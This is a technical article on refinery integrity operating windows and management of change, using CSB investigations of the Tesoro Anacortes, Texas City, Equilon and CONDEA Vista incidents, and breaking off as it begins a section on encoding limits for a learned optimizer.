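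A team can set a limit using published corrosion data, the licensor's experience or thickness measurements from past inspections. Jerold Danis, a metallurgical engineer writing for the American Institute of Chemical Engineers (AIChE, 2020), also recommends taking baseline samples. Some refiners want at least 12, which takes four weeks at three samples a week. A baseline shows where the unit normally runs but not where damage begins, so a team that bases its limits only on last year's readings may approve conditions that were already damaging the unit's steel.

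### Ranking the limits and writing the responses

The team then classifies each limit as critical, standard or informational. Davis bases the choice on risk, which combines the likelihood of a failure with its consequences. High-risk events get critical limits, medium-risk events get standard ones, and low-risk events get informational ones. The table below gives one example of each level. The crude unit in the first row is the refinery's main distillation unit.

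| Level | Example | Why it matters | Response |
|---|---|---|---|
| Critical | Low pH in the water that condenses at the top of a crude column | Acid can corrode the steel rapidly | Operator acts at once to restore the pH |
| Standard | Ammonium bisulfide concentration in a hydrotreater's air cooler | Corrosion speeds up over weeks or months | Operator adds wash water or cuts feed within a stated time; engineer is told |
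| Informational | Iron content of condensate | Dissolved iron suggests that steel upstream is corroding | Corrosion engineer follows the trend and may bring an inspection forward |

The iron limit differs from the others because iron is a result of corrosion. An operator cannot adjust the iron level directly, and by the time it rises, some metal has already corroded. The limit is still useful as a check on the other windows. If iron rises while pH and temperature stay within limits, the team has probably missed a corrosion mechanism or set a limit incorrectly.

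Ranking limits by risk alone can obscure how quickly an operator must respond. Some damage mechanisms are slow but could end in a fatal rupture, so a risk matrix may call for a critical limit even though the operator has weeks to respond. Others act within hours on a pipe that would leak nothing more hazardous than water. A reviewer should therefore look for separate entries for the severity of the failure and the rate of damage. The risk rank helps identify who should be involved, but the response deadline has to be based on the rate of damage.

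For low pH at the top of a crude column, the AIChE article suggests that the operator confirm that the neutralizer pump is working and inject more neutralizer and wash water. An inspector may also need to look for localized corrosion afterwards. Hall (2024), in *Managing an IOW Implementation Program from Development to Sustainment*, calls for a stronger response when equipment operates beyond the critical limit. The operator must return the equipment to normal conditions immediately, and an engineer should then assess whether it is still fit for service, because any damage to the metal remains after conditions return to normal.

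A site can work out a deadline for corrosion with simple arithmetic:

**longest excursion = acceptable extra metal loss ÷ (corrosion rate outside the window − planned rate)**

A site might expect a pipe to lose 0.1 mm of wall a year, but the pipe loses 5 mm a year when the water is too concentrated. If the site will accept an extra 0.1 mm of loss from one excursion, that excursion can last at most about 0.02 years, or a little over seven days.

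That week includes the time it takes to discover the problem. Detection takes up minutes of the crew's response time for a safe operating limit, but it can take days for a variable measured from laboratory samples. If the laboratory tests the water once a week, the whole week may pass before anyone sees the result. The site would then have to sample more often, or set the limit low enough that corrosion just beyond it is slow.

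Some damage mechanisms leave almost no time for sampling. In one published case, an acid line failed in 11 days. If its wall was 6 mm thick and thinned evenly, it lost more than half a millimetre a day, about 2,000 times the planned rate in the previous example. A weekly sample would give one or two readings before the leak. A critical limit on a fast mechanism therefore needs a continuous instrument, or at least a test on every shift.

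### A furnace tube at three temperatures

A 2010 ballot draft of RP 584, which predates the first published edition, illustrates the levels with a fired heater whose tubes have a design temperature of 950 °F. If the tube metal reaches the standard limit of 1000 °F, the operator must bring it below 950 °F within a preset time. If it reaches the critical limit of 1050 °F, the operator must act immediately or shut the heater down. These figures are only illustrative, because the right limits depend on the alloy, pressure and thickness of the tube.

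The response depends on duration because most of the damage is creep, the slow stretching of hot metal under load. Inspectioneering's *Thermal Fatigue* (2020) lists exposure time, metallurgy and fuel quality alongside temperatures beyond the window among the causes of heater damage. Engineers often estimate creep life with the Larson–Miller relation, which trades temperature against time. For a given alloy and stress:

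**T × (C + log₁₀ t) = constant**

T is the absolute temperature, here in degrees Fahrenheit plus 460, t is the time to rupture in hours, and C depends on the alloy but is often about 20. Suppose a tube would last 100,000 hours, a common design life, at 950 °F. With C at 20, the constant is 1,410 × 25, or 35,250, and the same relation gives the tube's life at higher temperatures.

| Metal temperature | Estimated life at the same stress | Design life used in one hour |
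|---|---|---|
| 950 °F | 100,000 hours (over 11 years) | 1 hour |
| 1000 °F | 13,900 hours (about 19 months) | 7 hours |
| 1050 °F | 2,200 hours (about 3 months) | 45 hours |

A day at 1000 °F uses up about a week of the tube's life, which a site can usually accept while it finds out why the tube is hot. A month uses up seven months and may mean replacing the tubes before the next planned shutdown. The standard limit therefore needs a time as well as a temperature. Without a deadline, each shift could leave an alarm at 1000 °F for the next shift to deal with.

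By the same calculation, an hour at 1050 °F uses up only about two days of tube life, but the reading is urgent because of what may be causing it. The oil flow may be failing, a flame may be touching the tube, or coke (a hard carbon deposit) may have built up inside and stopped the oil from cooling the metal. In any of these cases, the temperature may still be rising. The thermocouple also measures only one spot, and another part of the tube could be hotter. The operator has to act before knowing the cause.

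Creep damage also accumulates. Ten separate days at 1000 °F use as much of a tube's life as ten days in a row, even though each excursion might have ended before its deadline. Operators therefore need to limit total excursion time over the year as well as the length of each excursion. Even within the window, a tube held just below 950 °F ages much faster than one that usually runs at 900 °F.

### Hydrogen attack during a catalyst run

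The draft's other example is high temperature hydrogen attack, in which hydrogen weakens steel from within. According to CSB's *Catastrophic Rupture of Heat Exchanger* (2014), hydrogen molecules split at the metal's surface at high temperature and pressure, and the single atoms are small enough to diffuse into the steel. There they react with carbon to form methane, whose molecules are too large to diffuse out. Pressure builds up inside the metal and opens tiny fissures, which join into cracks. The reaction also removes carbon that helped make the steel strong.

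Two process variables, temperature and hydrogen partial pressure, drive the attack. Hydrogen partial pressure is the part of the total pressure that comes from hydrogen. If half the molecules in a gas at 500 psia (pounds per square inch, measured from a vacuum) are hydrogen, its hydrogen partial pressure is 250 psia.

Both can change over a run, the period between one catalyst replacement and the next. The catalyst in a hydrotreater gradually loses activity, and operators compensate by raising the reactor temperature, which also makes the equipment downstream hotter. Deposits may also build up in the heat exchangers, which then remove less heat, so hotter gas reaches the next exchanger. Conditions can therefore start inside the window and move outside it by the end of the run.

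For example, suppose a site limits a carbon steel exchanger to 450 °F. If the exchanger starts at 425 °F and gets 2 °F hotter each month, it will reach the limit after about 12 months and finish a two-year run at 473 °F, even without any failure or mistake. An engineer who checked only the start-of-run figures would approve a plan that keeps the exchanger outside its window for almost a year.

The site could end the run early, clean the exchangers more often, or build the hot section from steel that contains chromium, which resists hydrogen much better. Whichever it chooses, it has to compare the limit with the hottest conditions that each part of the equipment will reach. That requires measurements or a sound estimate of the conditions at each part, and a limit set where damage begins, both of which a refinery in Washington State lacked.

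### Anacortes, 2010

The naphtha hydrotreater at Tesoro's Anacortes refinery cleaned a light oil used to make gasoline. Six heat exchangers, in two parallel banks of three (A/B/C and D/E/F), used the hot fluid leaving the reactor to warm the fluid going in. The exchangers fouled badly, so about every six months workers took one bank out of service for cleaning while the other kept running.

On the night of 1 April 2010, workers were bringing the A/B/C bank back into service. The procedure specified one outside operator, but the job involved opening several heavy manual valves together, on different levels of the structure. The exchangers also had a history of leaking during start-up, and staff used jets of steam to control the leaks. Six more employees came to help. At 12:30 a.m., exchanger E, in the bank that had stayed in service, broke open along its welds. Hydrogen and naphtha at more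 than 500 °F escaped and caught fire, probably without a spark. All seven people near the exchangers died, some up to 22 days later.

The CSB found that hydrogen attack had severely weakened exchanger E, which was almost forty years old. The neighbouring exchanger B, which had the same design and ran under nearly identical conditions, had a crack that extended more than halfway around the shell and over a third of the way through the wall. Exchanger E had got about 75 °F hotter in the three minutes before the rupture, but similar swings had occurred in the previous three start-ups. Its temperature had not exceeded the design value of 650 °F, and the relief valve had not opened. Years of hydrogen attack had made the failure possible, and the temperature swing and the stress of start-up most likely explain why it happened that night.

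#### The Nelson curves

Refineries relied on the Nelson curves to judge whether a steel was safe from hydrogen attack. George Nelson drew the first set in 1949 from cases that the industry reported to him, and API later published them in RP 941, its recommended practice for steel in hot hydrogen service. The graph has hydrogen partial pressure on one axis and temperature on the other, with a line for each kind of steel. A steel may suffer hydrogen attack in conditions above its line, and engineers expected none below it. Carbon steel has the lowest line because it is the most vulnerable.

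The designers chose carbon steel for exchangers B and E because the design temperatures were below the line for that steel. They lined the hottest of the four sections of each shell with stainless steel to protect it from sulfur. The fabricators did not heat-treat the shell welds after making them, and the code did not require them to. Heat treatment relieves stress in the metal and makes it slightly more resistant to hydrogen. Investigators found hydrogen attack only near the welds.

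CSB used a computer model to estimate the temperatures and hydrogen pressures at different places in the exchangers. The stainless-lined section had probably run above the carbon steel curve at times but showed no hydrogen attack, most likely because the lining had protected it. The weld just beyond the lining had run slightly below the curve and was badly damaged. The coldest damaged weld had run as much as 120 °F below it. CSB concluded that the carbon steel curve was inaccurate and that nobody could rely on it to prevent failures.

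The 120 °F figure is weaker evidence than it first appears, because the model contains a good deal of guesswork. Investigators had to assume how the deposits were distributed, and they had data only for 2007 to 2010. If the exchangers ran hotter in earlier decades, some of the damage could date from then.

The CSB learned of at least eight other recent refinery incidents in which hydrogen attack reportedly occurred below the carbon steel curve, and API issued an industry alert about such cases in 2011. The curves were based on companies' own reports of past failures, in which process conditions were poorly defined and inconsistent. A point on the graph might give the average temperature of a vessel that had cracked at its hottest spot. Two years before the rupture, an API technical report warned users not to expect a simple boundary between safe and unsafe conditions.

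CSB recommended a much lower limit that would prohibit carbon steel in processes above 400 °F and 50 psia of hydrogen (Claims Journal, *Final Report on Tesoro Explosion Released*, 2014). CSB's *Preventive Maintenance* gives the same threshold and says that the earlier curves did not include several cases where steel had failed below the line. In 2016, API added a lower curve for carbon steel welds without heat treatment, and CSB issued a safety alert on the subject that August (CSB, 2016).

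#### What Tesoro did not know

The refinery measured temperatures where the fluids entered and left each bank, but not between the exchangers, so nobody knew how hot the fluid was when it entered or left exchanger E. The CSB found a record of only one measurement between exchangers, a surface temperature of 455 °F taken in 1998 at the inlet to either B or E.

Corrosion specialists had periodically reviewed the refinery for Shell, which owned it until 1998, and then for Tesoro. They relied mainly on the design conditions for B and E, 504 °F and 291 psia of hydrogen, which fell safely below the curve. Using the same figures, an API method for ranking inspections gave a rating of "Low Susceptibility" to hydrogen attack. If the team had been setting integrity operating windows, that rating could have led them to omit hydrogen attack or give it an informational limit.

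The design figures did not reflect modifications that had raised the unit's capacity by 64% over the years. In 1995, Shell studied the hazards of changes that could increase the hydrogen partial pressure in the exchangers, but did not consider whether the increase would cause hydrogen attack. Fouling made some sections hotter still. Tesoro's procedure required an inspection for hydrogen attack if conditions came within 25 °F or 25 psia of the curve. The model suggests that conditions did come that close, but without measurements nobody had reason to apply the rule.

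An inspection might not have saved the exchanger. Early damage can be microscopic and confined to small areas, and few inspectors have the skill to find it. By the time large cracks are easy to see, the vessel may be close to failure. Tesoro's own *Anacortes NHT Investigation Report* (2011) lists the failure to detect the damage before the rupture as a contributing factor. An integrity window is most valuable for a mechanism like this, because keeping the steel out of harmful conditions is more reliable than looking for damage later. Using steel that hydrogen does not attack is better still, and Tesoro used more resistant materials in the replacement exchangers and installed instruments to monitor each exchanger.

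More instruments alone would not have been enough. A thermometer between the exchangers might have shown that the damaged welds were below the Nelson curve, which could have reassured engineers. The lower limit that CSB later proposed would have exposed the problem without new measurements, since even the design conditions were more than 100 °F above it. When a limit is uncertain, a wide margin can also protect against poor data.

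The CSB criticized the refinery for requiring proof that a condition was dangerous before acting on it, when it should have required proof that the condition was safe. A reviewer can apply this to any integrity window by asking where the limit came from and what measurements show that the equipment is inside it. A claim that the equipment is "below the curve" is insufficient without the data behind the curve and the temperature of the metal.

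### How programmes fail

Many sites define good windows and then stop using them. Hall, a consultant at AVH Engineering, reports that some organizations do not fully understand the purpose of the windows, that sites often define limits without setting up a full programme to manage them, and that those that do set one up fail to sustain it. *Potholes on the Road to IOW Implementation* (Reynolds, 2020) describes pitfalls in creating the windows, introducing them in the operating units, and managing them afterwards. Hall and Reynolds are both consultants describing their own experience, and neither gives a failure rate. However, API's *Integrity Operating Windows, Second Edition* (2021) has a new annex on barriers to implementation, so API evidently considers the problem common enough to need its own guidance.

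A site may set a limit on pH and then discover that the pipe has no sample point. If the site does not allow welding while the unit is running, installing one has to wait for the next planned shutdown, which may be years away. The AIChE article recommends installing the points for critical limits first and starting to monitor elsewhere in the meantime. Until a point is installed, the site cannot monitor that limit, and the register should record this. A reviewer can quickly find such gaps by asking for the date of the last reading on each variable.

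The laboratory may also lack the capacity for the extra tests. Managers will then be tempted to take fewer samples, although the saving may be small compared with the cost of an unplanned shutdown. The AIChE article suggests keeping the full sampling frequency for perhaps two years or more, then reducing it only after everyone involved has considered the risk and recorded the decision through management of change.

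Unclear ownership causes slower damage. The AIChE article recommends that a senior manager sponsor the programme and that one person, ideally an experienced process engineer, run it across the site as their main job. Each unit also needs its own steward, such as the chief operator. If inspectors try to start the programme without senior support, they may find that operators and laboratory staff have other priorities. A new steward needs formal training, since a quick conversation with the departing one is unlikely to cover everything.

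At Anacortes, a mechanical engineer had worked on the start-up leaks from the hydrotreater's exchangers, changing procedures and having the gasket surfaces repaired. CSB reports that progress stopped after the engineer left Tesoro, because communication was poor and nobody was tracking the work. In 2006, the refinery also ended a review of its corrosion control programme after concluding that the law did not require it.

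The AIChE article advises caution about deleting windows when inspectors open the equipment at a planned shutdown and find no damage, since the metal may be sound because the crew stayed within those limits. If inspectors find unexpected damage, the team should add a window or change an existing one. Davis also recommends an audit at least every three years.

The last common failure is that nobody tells the integrity engineers when the process changes. Davis notes that a slightly higher temperature can greatly increase a corrosion rate, and that more sulfur in the crude can cause damage where nobody expected it. The people who buy the crude or choose the set points may not know that the integrity engineers based a window on the old conditions.

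## Tracking excursions and reviewing changes

A site learns of a change in its process either when a variable crosses a limit or when someone proposes the change before making it. The limits determine which readings count as excursions and, at most sites, which changes people have to propose.

### How a site detects an excursion

A control system records each alarm in an event log, so the simplest way to find excursions is to search the log. Emerson's *Operational Limits*, a white paper from a company that sells monitoring tools, warns that the log can miss excursions if a limit has no alarm or someone has disabled the alarm. A site can instead search its historian, the database of the plant's past readings. But historians often compress their data, which can hide a short peak. Suppose column pressure jumps from 2.0 to 2.25 bar gauge for 20 seconds, crossing the safe operating limit of 2.2.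 A historian that keeps only one-minute averages will show 2.08 bar and no excursion. Emerson prefers to compare live readings with the limits, which avoids both problems.

Some variables have no instrument, so the site depends on laboratory samples and operators' readings from shift rounds. A sample can show that a variable is outside its limit, but not when it crossed the limit. If Monday's sample was inside the window and Thursday's is outside, the excursion could have lasted three hours or three days. For a fast damage mechanism, the cautious choice is to count from Monday. The site also has to notice when a sample is missing. In the integrity software that Cenosco's *IOW Main Screen* describes, each limit has a measurement frequency and a work centre responsible for monitoring it, so someone can check whether readings are arriving on time.

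A site can measure excursions by their number, the longest one, or the total time outside the limit. Cenosco's *Reviewing IOW Exceedances and Analyzing Data* describes software that tracks a limit only after the user sets an allowance for at least one of these. Total time alone doesn't distinguish thirty one-hour excursions from one thirty-hour excursion. Both may expose the steel to as much corrosion, but the thirty short ones suggest a control problem, and each relied on an operator to respond. The site also needs a rule for a variable that hovers at its limit and crosses it dozens of times in an hour. It might decide that an excursion ends only when the variable has stayed within the limit for 15 minutes.

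Emerson also recommends recording how long a variable spends between its alarm and its trip. The variable has not reached its trip point during that time, but operators have less time to respond if something else goes wrong.

### Who needs to know

The level of the limit determines who should hear about an excursion. The shift supervisor and unit engineer normally hear about a critical excursion the same day, and the engineer follows up on a standard one after the operator has responded. Informational limits are mainly for specialists such as corrosion engineers and inspectors. *Using Rolling Averages for IOW “Informational” Monitoring* (Gysbers, 2017) quotes RP 584 as saying that these limits may have no alarm. If operators cannot control the variable, their main duty is to make sure the specialist learns of the excursion.

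Gysbers, a corrosion expert at Becht, finds that plant staff often neglect these limits. The staff argue that monitoring a variable they cannot control is pointless and that the limits produce many unhelpful warnings. To address the warnings, he recommends using a rolling average, which is the mean of the most recent readings, recalculated whenever a new one arrives.

Suppose a site takes three samples of condensate a week and has an informational limit of 1.0 mg of iron per litre. The readings alternate between 0.5 and 1.3, so half of them exceed the limit even though the average is 0.9. Then corrosion upstream increases and adds 0.3 to every reading. The readings now alternate between 0.8 and 1.6, so half of them still exceed the limit, and anyone counting warnings would see no difference. An average of the last 12 samples, however, would rise by 0.025 with each new sample and exceed the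 limit at the fifth, in less than two weeks.

An average can hide short events. This matters little when damage builds up gradually, but some mechanisms start abruptly. Gysbers gives the example of wet chloride salts, which form once conditions cross a threshold. A few hours past that threshold might barely move a four-week average, so the site should also keep a limit on individual readings.

Many programmes never study trends. According to Inspectioneering (2018), most only alert the operator to bring the variable back, with little thought for how the year's excursions should change the inspection plan. The earlier pipe loses 0.1 mm of wall a year inside its window and 5 mm a year outside it. If it spends 20 days of the year outside, it loses about 0.37 mm, or nearly four years' planned loss. Even if operators handled each excursion correctly, the inspector still needs to measure the pipe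 sooner.

Inspectioneering adds that a programme can easily generate hundreds of notifications a month. Vysus Group, a consultancy, warns that badly chosen windows cause so many alarms that people come to accept breaches as normal because nothing bad has followed, which it calls "normalization of deviation".

### Excursions as a leading indicator

API RP 754 is the US refining and petrochemical industry's standard for measuring process safety performance. Its first edition came out in 2010, and API's *Recommended Practice 754* (2021) is the third. CSB's *The 20th Anniversary of the 2005 Fatal BP America Refinery Explosion* explains that companies used to rely on personal injury figures, such as slips and falls, which gave little warning of explosions.

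The standard has four tiers of indicators. Tiers 1 and 2 cover actual releases and their consequences, with the most serious in Tier 1. Both are suitable for national public reporting. Tier 3 covers challenges to the safety systems, including excursions past safe operating limits. Tier 4 measures how well the site carries out its safety work, such as whether it completes inspections on time. Tiers 3 and 4 are for use within a facility.

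An excursion counts as a leading indicator because it can warn of a release before one happens. The Center for Chemical Process Safety (CCPS), an industry-sponsored body within the American Institute of Chemical Engineers, acknowledges in its *Process Safety Metrics Guide for Leading and Lagging Indicators* (2022) that a near miss could be called a lagging indicator because it has already happened. It adds that many companies still use near misses as a substitute for a leading indicator.

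CCPS considers Tier 3 indicators too specific to each facility for comparisons between companies. One reason is that companies calculate and apply safe operating limits in many different ways. *Don't Let Your Safe Operating Limits Leave You S-O-L (Out of Luck)* (2019), a conference paper, warns that this variation may make excursion counts less useful. If a site raised the column's limit from 2.2 to 2.3 bar, it would record fewer excursions without running the column any differently. When a count falls, reviewers should therefore check whether the site has changed any limits. A count can also rise without operation getting worse, since CCPS notes that near-miss reports tend to increase at first when a site gets better at reporting them.

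A count of zero excursions can also mean that nobody set a limit or turned on the reporting. At BP's Texas City refinery, nobody had done either for one tower.

### Texas City, 2005

The raffinate splitter at Texas City was a distillation tower 170 feet tall. Its level transmitter covered only a five-foot span within the bottom nine feet, and the start-up procedure was to fill the tower to the middle of that span, about 6.5 feet. Once the liquid rose above the span, the board operator had no ready way to know how much the tower held.

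On 23 March 2005, operators fed the tower for three hours without removing any liquid from the bottom. CSB (2005) reported in its preliminary findings that the level indicator was faulty and a separate high-level alarm failed to sound. The tower overflowed, its relief valves opened, and flammable liquid erupted from a disposal stack open to the air. The vapour ignited, probably at an idling vehicle. The explosion killed 15 people working in or near trailers beside the unit and injured 180.

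CSB's *Refinery Explosion and Fire* (2007) examined the control system's records of 19 start-ups over five years, including the last one. They show how ordinary a high level had become:

| What the records show | Start-ups or occurrences |
|---|---|
| Level rose beyond the transmitter's range | 15 of 19 start-ups |
| Level stayed out of range for over an hour | 8 of 19 start-ups |
| Level passed the high alarm | 65 times, for more than 50 hours in total |
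| Level passed the low alarm | 9 times, for slightly more than 5 hours in total |
| Pressure exceeded the procedure's alarm setting | 14 of 19 start-ups |
| Level and pressure both stayed within range | 1 of 19 start-ups |

The operators overfilled the tower to avoid running it empty, because the level swung widely during start-up and an empty tower could lead to serious damage to the furnace that heated its contents. The CSB concluded that they did not know the danger of a high level, which BP's training did not cover. Each start-up that ended without an accident would have made overfilling look safer.

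BP did not investigate any of the 18 earlier start-ups. In two of them, the pressure exceeded the relief valves' settings and probably lifted the valves. Managers had access to the records, but engineers and supervisors told the CSB they were unaware of the deviations.

BP had a programme for this purpose that stored limits and readings electronically. A repeated or prolonged excursion past a "not to exceed" limit was supposed to trigger an incident report or a management of change review. Refinery managers described the programme to BP's corporate managers as an important control on risk, but nobody had ever activated the feature that reported excursions to operations managers. The feature would not have reported the tower's level anyway, because BP had not set a high limit for the level. The tower's only safe operating limit was a pressure of 70 psi gauge, which was out of date because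 BP had reduced the maximum allowable pressure to 40 psi gauge in 2003.

BP's policy required a review before anyone modified a start-up procedure, but managers let operators and supervisors add, remove and alter steps without one, or write "N/A" beside a step and use another method. The refinery still certified the procedures as current every year.

### What the change rule requires

Paragraph (l) of OSHA's rule (eCFR) requires employers to have written procedures for managing any change to the chemicals, technology, equipment or operating procedures of a covered process. The same duty applies when a change to a facility affects such a process. The paragraph exempts only a "replacement in kind", defined as "a replacement which satisfies the design specification".

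Replacing a worn pump with one from another manufacturer can therefore be a replacement in kind if the new pump meets the specification. The exemption depends heavily on what the specification includes. If it gives a gasket's size but not its material, a fitter could install one that dissolves in the process fluid and claim that it met the specification. When the specification lacks detail, it is safer to treat the replacement as a change.

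The employer must address five matters before making any change. The table uses the invented column from earlier sections, where the site wants to raise the standard limit on column pressure from 1.6 to 1.7 bar gauge.

| Matter in the rule | What the site might write |
|---|---|
| Technical basis | The corrosion engineer's estimate of metal loss at the higher pressure, with the data behind it |
| Impact on safety and health | At full load, pressure could rise from the standard limit to the safe operating limit in 2.2 minutes instead of 2.7 |
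| Modifications to operating procedures | New value in the procedure, the alarm settings and the limits register |
| Necessary time period | Until the site cleans the condenser, with a date |
| Authorization requirements | Signatures from operations, the corrosion engineer and process safety |

A weak review often has an entry in every box but no reasoning. "Operations request" is not a technical basis, and "none" under safety impact needs an explanation.

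The employer must also train and inform operators, as well as maintenance and contract workers whose tasks will change, before start-up of the process or the affected part of it. This wording fits new equipment better than a new limit on a running unit, since there may be no start-up. For the training to be useful, a site would need to complete it before the new limit takes effect and include the crews who are off shift that week.

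The rule does not require a review of changes in staffing, budgets or organization, even though these can determine whether a crew could handle an upset. After Texas City, CSB recommended that OSHA require such reviews. In March 2025, CSB still classed OSHA's response as unacceptable.

### Changes inside the limits

Appendix C to the rule gives guidance on what counts as a change. Changes in process technology can result from:

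- production rates
- raw materials
- experimentation
- equipment unavailability
- new equipment
- new product development
- a change in catalyst
- "changes in operating conditions to improve yield or quality".

The last item makes explicit that running a unit differently to get more product from it can be a change in technology, even if the equipment is unchanged. The appendix also lists computer program revisions and changes in alarms and interlocks as changes to equipment. Appendix C is nonmandatory and states that it neither adds to nor detracts from the rule's requirements. An inspector could therefore use it to interpret paragraph (l) but could not cite a site for breaching the appendix.

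The same appendix says that operators must have the flexibility to maintain safe operation within the established parameters, and that any operation outside them requires review and approval under a written procedure. The usual working convention follows from this and requires review for changing a limit or operating outside it, but not for moves within approved limits.

The convention is practical because operators adjust set points many times in a shift, and reviewing each adjustment would halt the plant. But it is hard to reconcile with the list's item on yield. Suppose engineers raise a heater's normal outlet temperature by 5 degrees to improve yield, and the new value is still inside every limit. The convention requires no review, but the list may well require one because the engineers changed the operating conditions to improve yield. A sensible reading is that the flexibility covers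 everyday adjustments that keep the unit steady, while a lasting change in where the unit runs should be reviewed even if it stays inside the limits. The appendix does not say this, though, and many sites check only whether the new value is inside the limits.

Under the simpler test, a change is reviewed only if it crosses a limit, so a wide limit lets large changes through. A variable with no limit can move any distance without review. At Texas City, the policy required a review before anyone deliberately ran outside the safe operating limits, but the level had no such limit. An engineer who sets a limit therefore also decides which future changes other people will review, usually without thinking of it that way.

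A change review cannot permit deliberate operation past a safe operating limit, because such a limit by definition allows none. If the site wants to run there, it has to justify a new limit. In an upset, the operator carries out the prewritten action first and the paperwork follows. The register may, however, allow some time outside an integrity window, and a review becomes necessary when the site wants to stay outside longer than that.

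### The Equilon coker fire, 1998

The convention works only if the people on shift recognize that they have left normal operation. The people on shift at Equilon Enterprises' refinery in Anacortes, Washington (not Tesoro's refinery), faced a condition for which they had no procedure. The account below comes from the CSB's August 2001 safety bulletin, *Management of Change*.

A delayed coker heats tar-like oil to make lighter products and leaves behind coke, a solid similar to coal. The coke collects in tall drums. When one drum is full, operators divert the oil to an empty one and cool the full drum with steam and then water. The steam drives off the remaining volatile oil and opens passages through the tar for the water. Workers then open the top and bottom of the drum and cut out the coke.

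On 24 November 1998, a storm cut off the refinery's electricity. One drum had been filling for about an hour and was roughly 7% full. Power came back after two hours, but steam took another ten hours. By then, the tar in the pipe leading to the drum had cooled and begun to solidify, and operators could not get steam into the drum by the normal route.

A similar situation had arisen at the refinery in 1996. Operators had cooled a partly filled drum with water, and when they opened it, a torrent of water, heavy oil and coke poured out. An internal investigation team recommended written procedures for partly filled drums, but nobody completed them.

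The process supervisor remembered that incident. He told the night shift not to add water and to let the drum stand and cool. In the morning, he met the operators to decide how to empty it. No engineers attended. The exposed part of the drum's bottom flange felt cool. Temperature sensors on the outside of the drum, beneath its insulation, read about 230 °F, compared with 800 °F for a typical full drum. One operator suggested adding 100 barrels of water, but the supervisor was worried about a repeat of 1996. They concluded that the drum could not be very hot inside and that they could open it safely if they injected some steam first.

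An operator connected a steam hose to the oil inlet. The top of the pipe warmed up but the bottom stayed cool, so little steam was probably getting through. As a precaution, the crew kept the number of people to a minimum, and the workers who removed the bolts wore breathing apparatus because the weak steam flow might have left toxic compounds in the tar. They lifted off the top head and unbolted the bottom one, which a hydraulic dolly held in place. When the operator lowered the dolly, witnesses heard a whoosh and saw a white cloud come out of the drum. The hot vapour burst into flames and killed the supervisor, an operator and four contract workers.

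Only the material next to the drum's walls had cooled. It insulated the core, where the remaining heat kept breaking down the oil and produced a pocket of hot, volatile liquid under pressure. The crew had waited about 37 hours, but CSB noted that a heat transfer calculation would have shown that the contents needed weeks to cool by losing heat to the air.

The sensors were probably reading correctly. The crew mistook the temperature of the wall for the temperature of the contents, which was easy to do because steam and water pass through the whole drum in normal operation. The lesson they took from 1996 also led them to avoid water, which normally cools the core. The useful trigger would have been a partly filled drum that had not received its normal steam. A high temperature limit on those sensors would not have helped, because 230 °F was far below the usual reading.

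The crew had time to call an engineer. The CSB pointed out that they were not in an emergency that required a quick decision. The CSB thought a team with experience in operations, safety procedures and engineering calculations could have prevented the fire, and that the procedures recommended in 1996 might have made it less likely.

In the bulletin's second case, at CONDEA Vista's detergent chemicals plant in Baltimore six weeks earlier, a chemist and an engineer did analyse the problem. The plant had changed its catalyst process about three months before, and sludge had blocked a reactor's outlet. They tested a sample and recommended adding water quickly to dissolve the sludge and absorb the heat. They went home after the reactor's temperature appeared to stabilize, but the sensor was in a stagnant pipe and did not show the process temperature. Two supervisors then agreed by telephone to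 try a short burst of steam. The written instruction to the night shift was one line long and omitted that the burst should be short. The operator injected steam continuously, and within minutes the reactor exploded, injuring four people.

The CSB advised applying management of change to abnormal situations and deviations from standard operating conditions as well as to planned alterations. Sites should define safe limits and train people to recognize significant deviations. Management then has to bring together the right specialists, choose a suitable hazard analysis, and have someone at a level that matches the risk approve the plan. The new procedure and its hazards should be in writing. EHS Today's *CSB Bulletin Says 'Managing Change' Is Essential to Safety* (2001) also lists periodic audits and training that matches the procedure's complexity.

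The bulletin also quotes 1989 CCPS guidance, under which a variance should explain the deviation and the reason for it, assess the hazards, list the control measures and state how long it will last. The Torrance variance shows that a site can have such a document and still miss the hazard if nobody checks it against the plant's current condition.

### Drift and temporary changes

Most changes that escape review are less dramatic than a half-empty coke drum. Gysbers reports that drifting operating conditions often increased damage in the reliability incidents he helped investigate. His examples include feed changes, gradual rate increases and rerouted streams. Staff often make these changes without a thorough review because they do not realize that the changes affect the steel, and because there is no informational limit to alert them.

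Each step can be too small for anyone to question. In the hydrotreater described earlier, the wash water contained 5.7% ammonium bisulfide, against a limit of 6%. If the feed rate rose by 1% a month and nobody added water, the concentration would pass the limit within six months. After a year, the feed rate would be nearly 13% higher without anyone having proposed an increase of that size.

An auditor can look for drift in the historian by comparing the monthly averages of perhaps twenty variables with the values that the last process hazard analysis assumed. The change files will not show drift, since by definition nobody opened one for it. For each variable that has moved substantially, the site should be able to produce a change review or explain why the move did not need one. Feed purchasing records will show any change of crude. The auditor should also compare the alarm and trip settings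 in the control system with the limits register, since a difference may mean that someone has moved a limit without approval.

Even a properly reviewed temporary change may stay in place after its review has expired. Appendix C warns that temporary changes have caused a number of catastrophes and tend to become permanent without a monitored time limit. It also requires a check that the site has returned the equipment and procedures to their original condition. An auditor can sort the open temporary changes by expiry date, inspect the oldest ones, and count how many times managers have extended each.

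Other temporary changes never reach the register at all. They are more likely to appear in:

- lists of bypassed trips and disabled alarms
- controllers that operators have left in manual for weeks
- completed procedures with steps marked "N/A"
- shift logs and written instructions to the night shift, such as those at Equilon and CONDEA Vista.

OSHA's rule requires a compliance audit at least every three years, by at least one person who knows the process. Appendix C to the rule recommends that auditors interview staff at all levels, watch the work and take a large enough sample to be confident in the result. BP audited Texas City in 2001 and 2004. The CSB found that both audits lasted a week and concentrated on management systems rather than on what people did in the units. The 2001 team found that operating units had made changes without review and that some procedures were out of date,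 but neither team's findings mentioned the unit that later exploded.

A small sample of the right records would probably have been enough to reveal the problem. The level had gone off the scale in 14 of the 18 start-ups before the last one, so a reviewer who checked the level in two of them at random would have had about a 96% chance of finding at least one excursion.

Auditors also need to check that the actions required by a change review were carried out. In 2001, the Texas City refinery reviewed a plan to give one board operator responsibility for a third unit. The review called for a simulator or regular drills in which crews would talk through their response to an emergency. The file recorded that the refinery had developed the drill programme, but internal audits in 2003 and 2004 found no evidence that it was in effect.

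## Turning the limits into constraints on a learned optimizer

Engineers write a limits register for people. An operator who reads "cut heater firing at once" knows which controller to use and can often tell when a reading is false. A learned optimizer works only with numbers, so someone has to turn each line of the register into a condition the software can check. Some lines convert well, but others lose what made them useful.

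### Six lines of a register

The invented register below covers the heater and distillation column from earlier sections. Flooding, in the third line, happens when vapour rises too fast for liquid to drain down the column.

| Variable | Limit | Required response | How the site knows the value |
|---|---|---|---|
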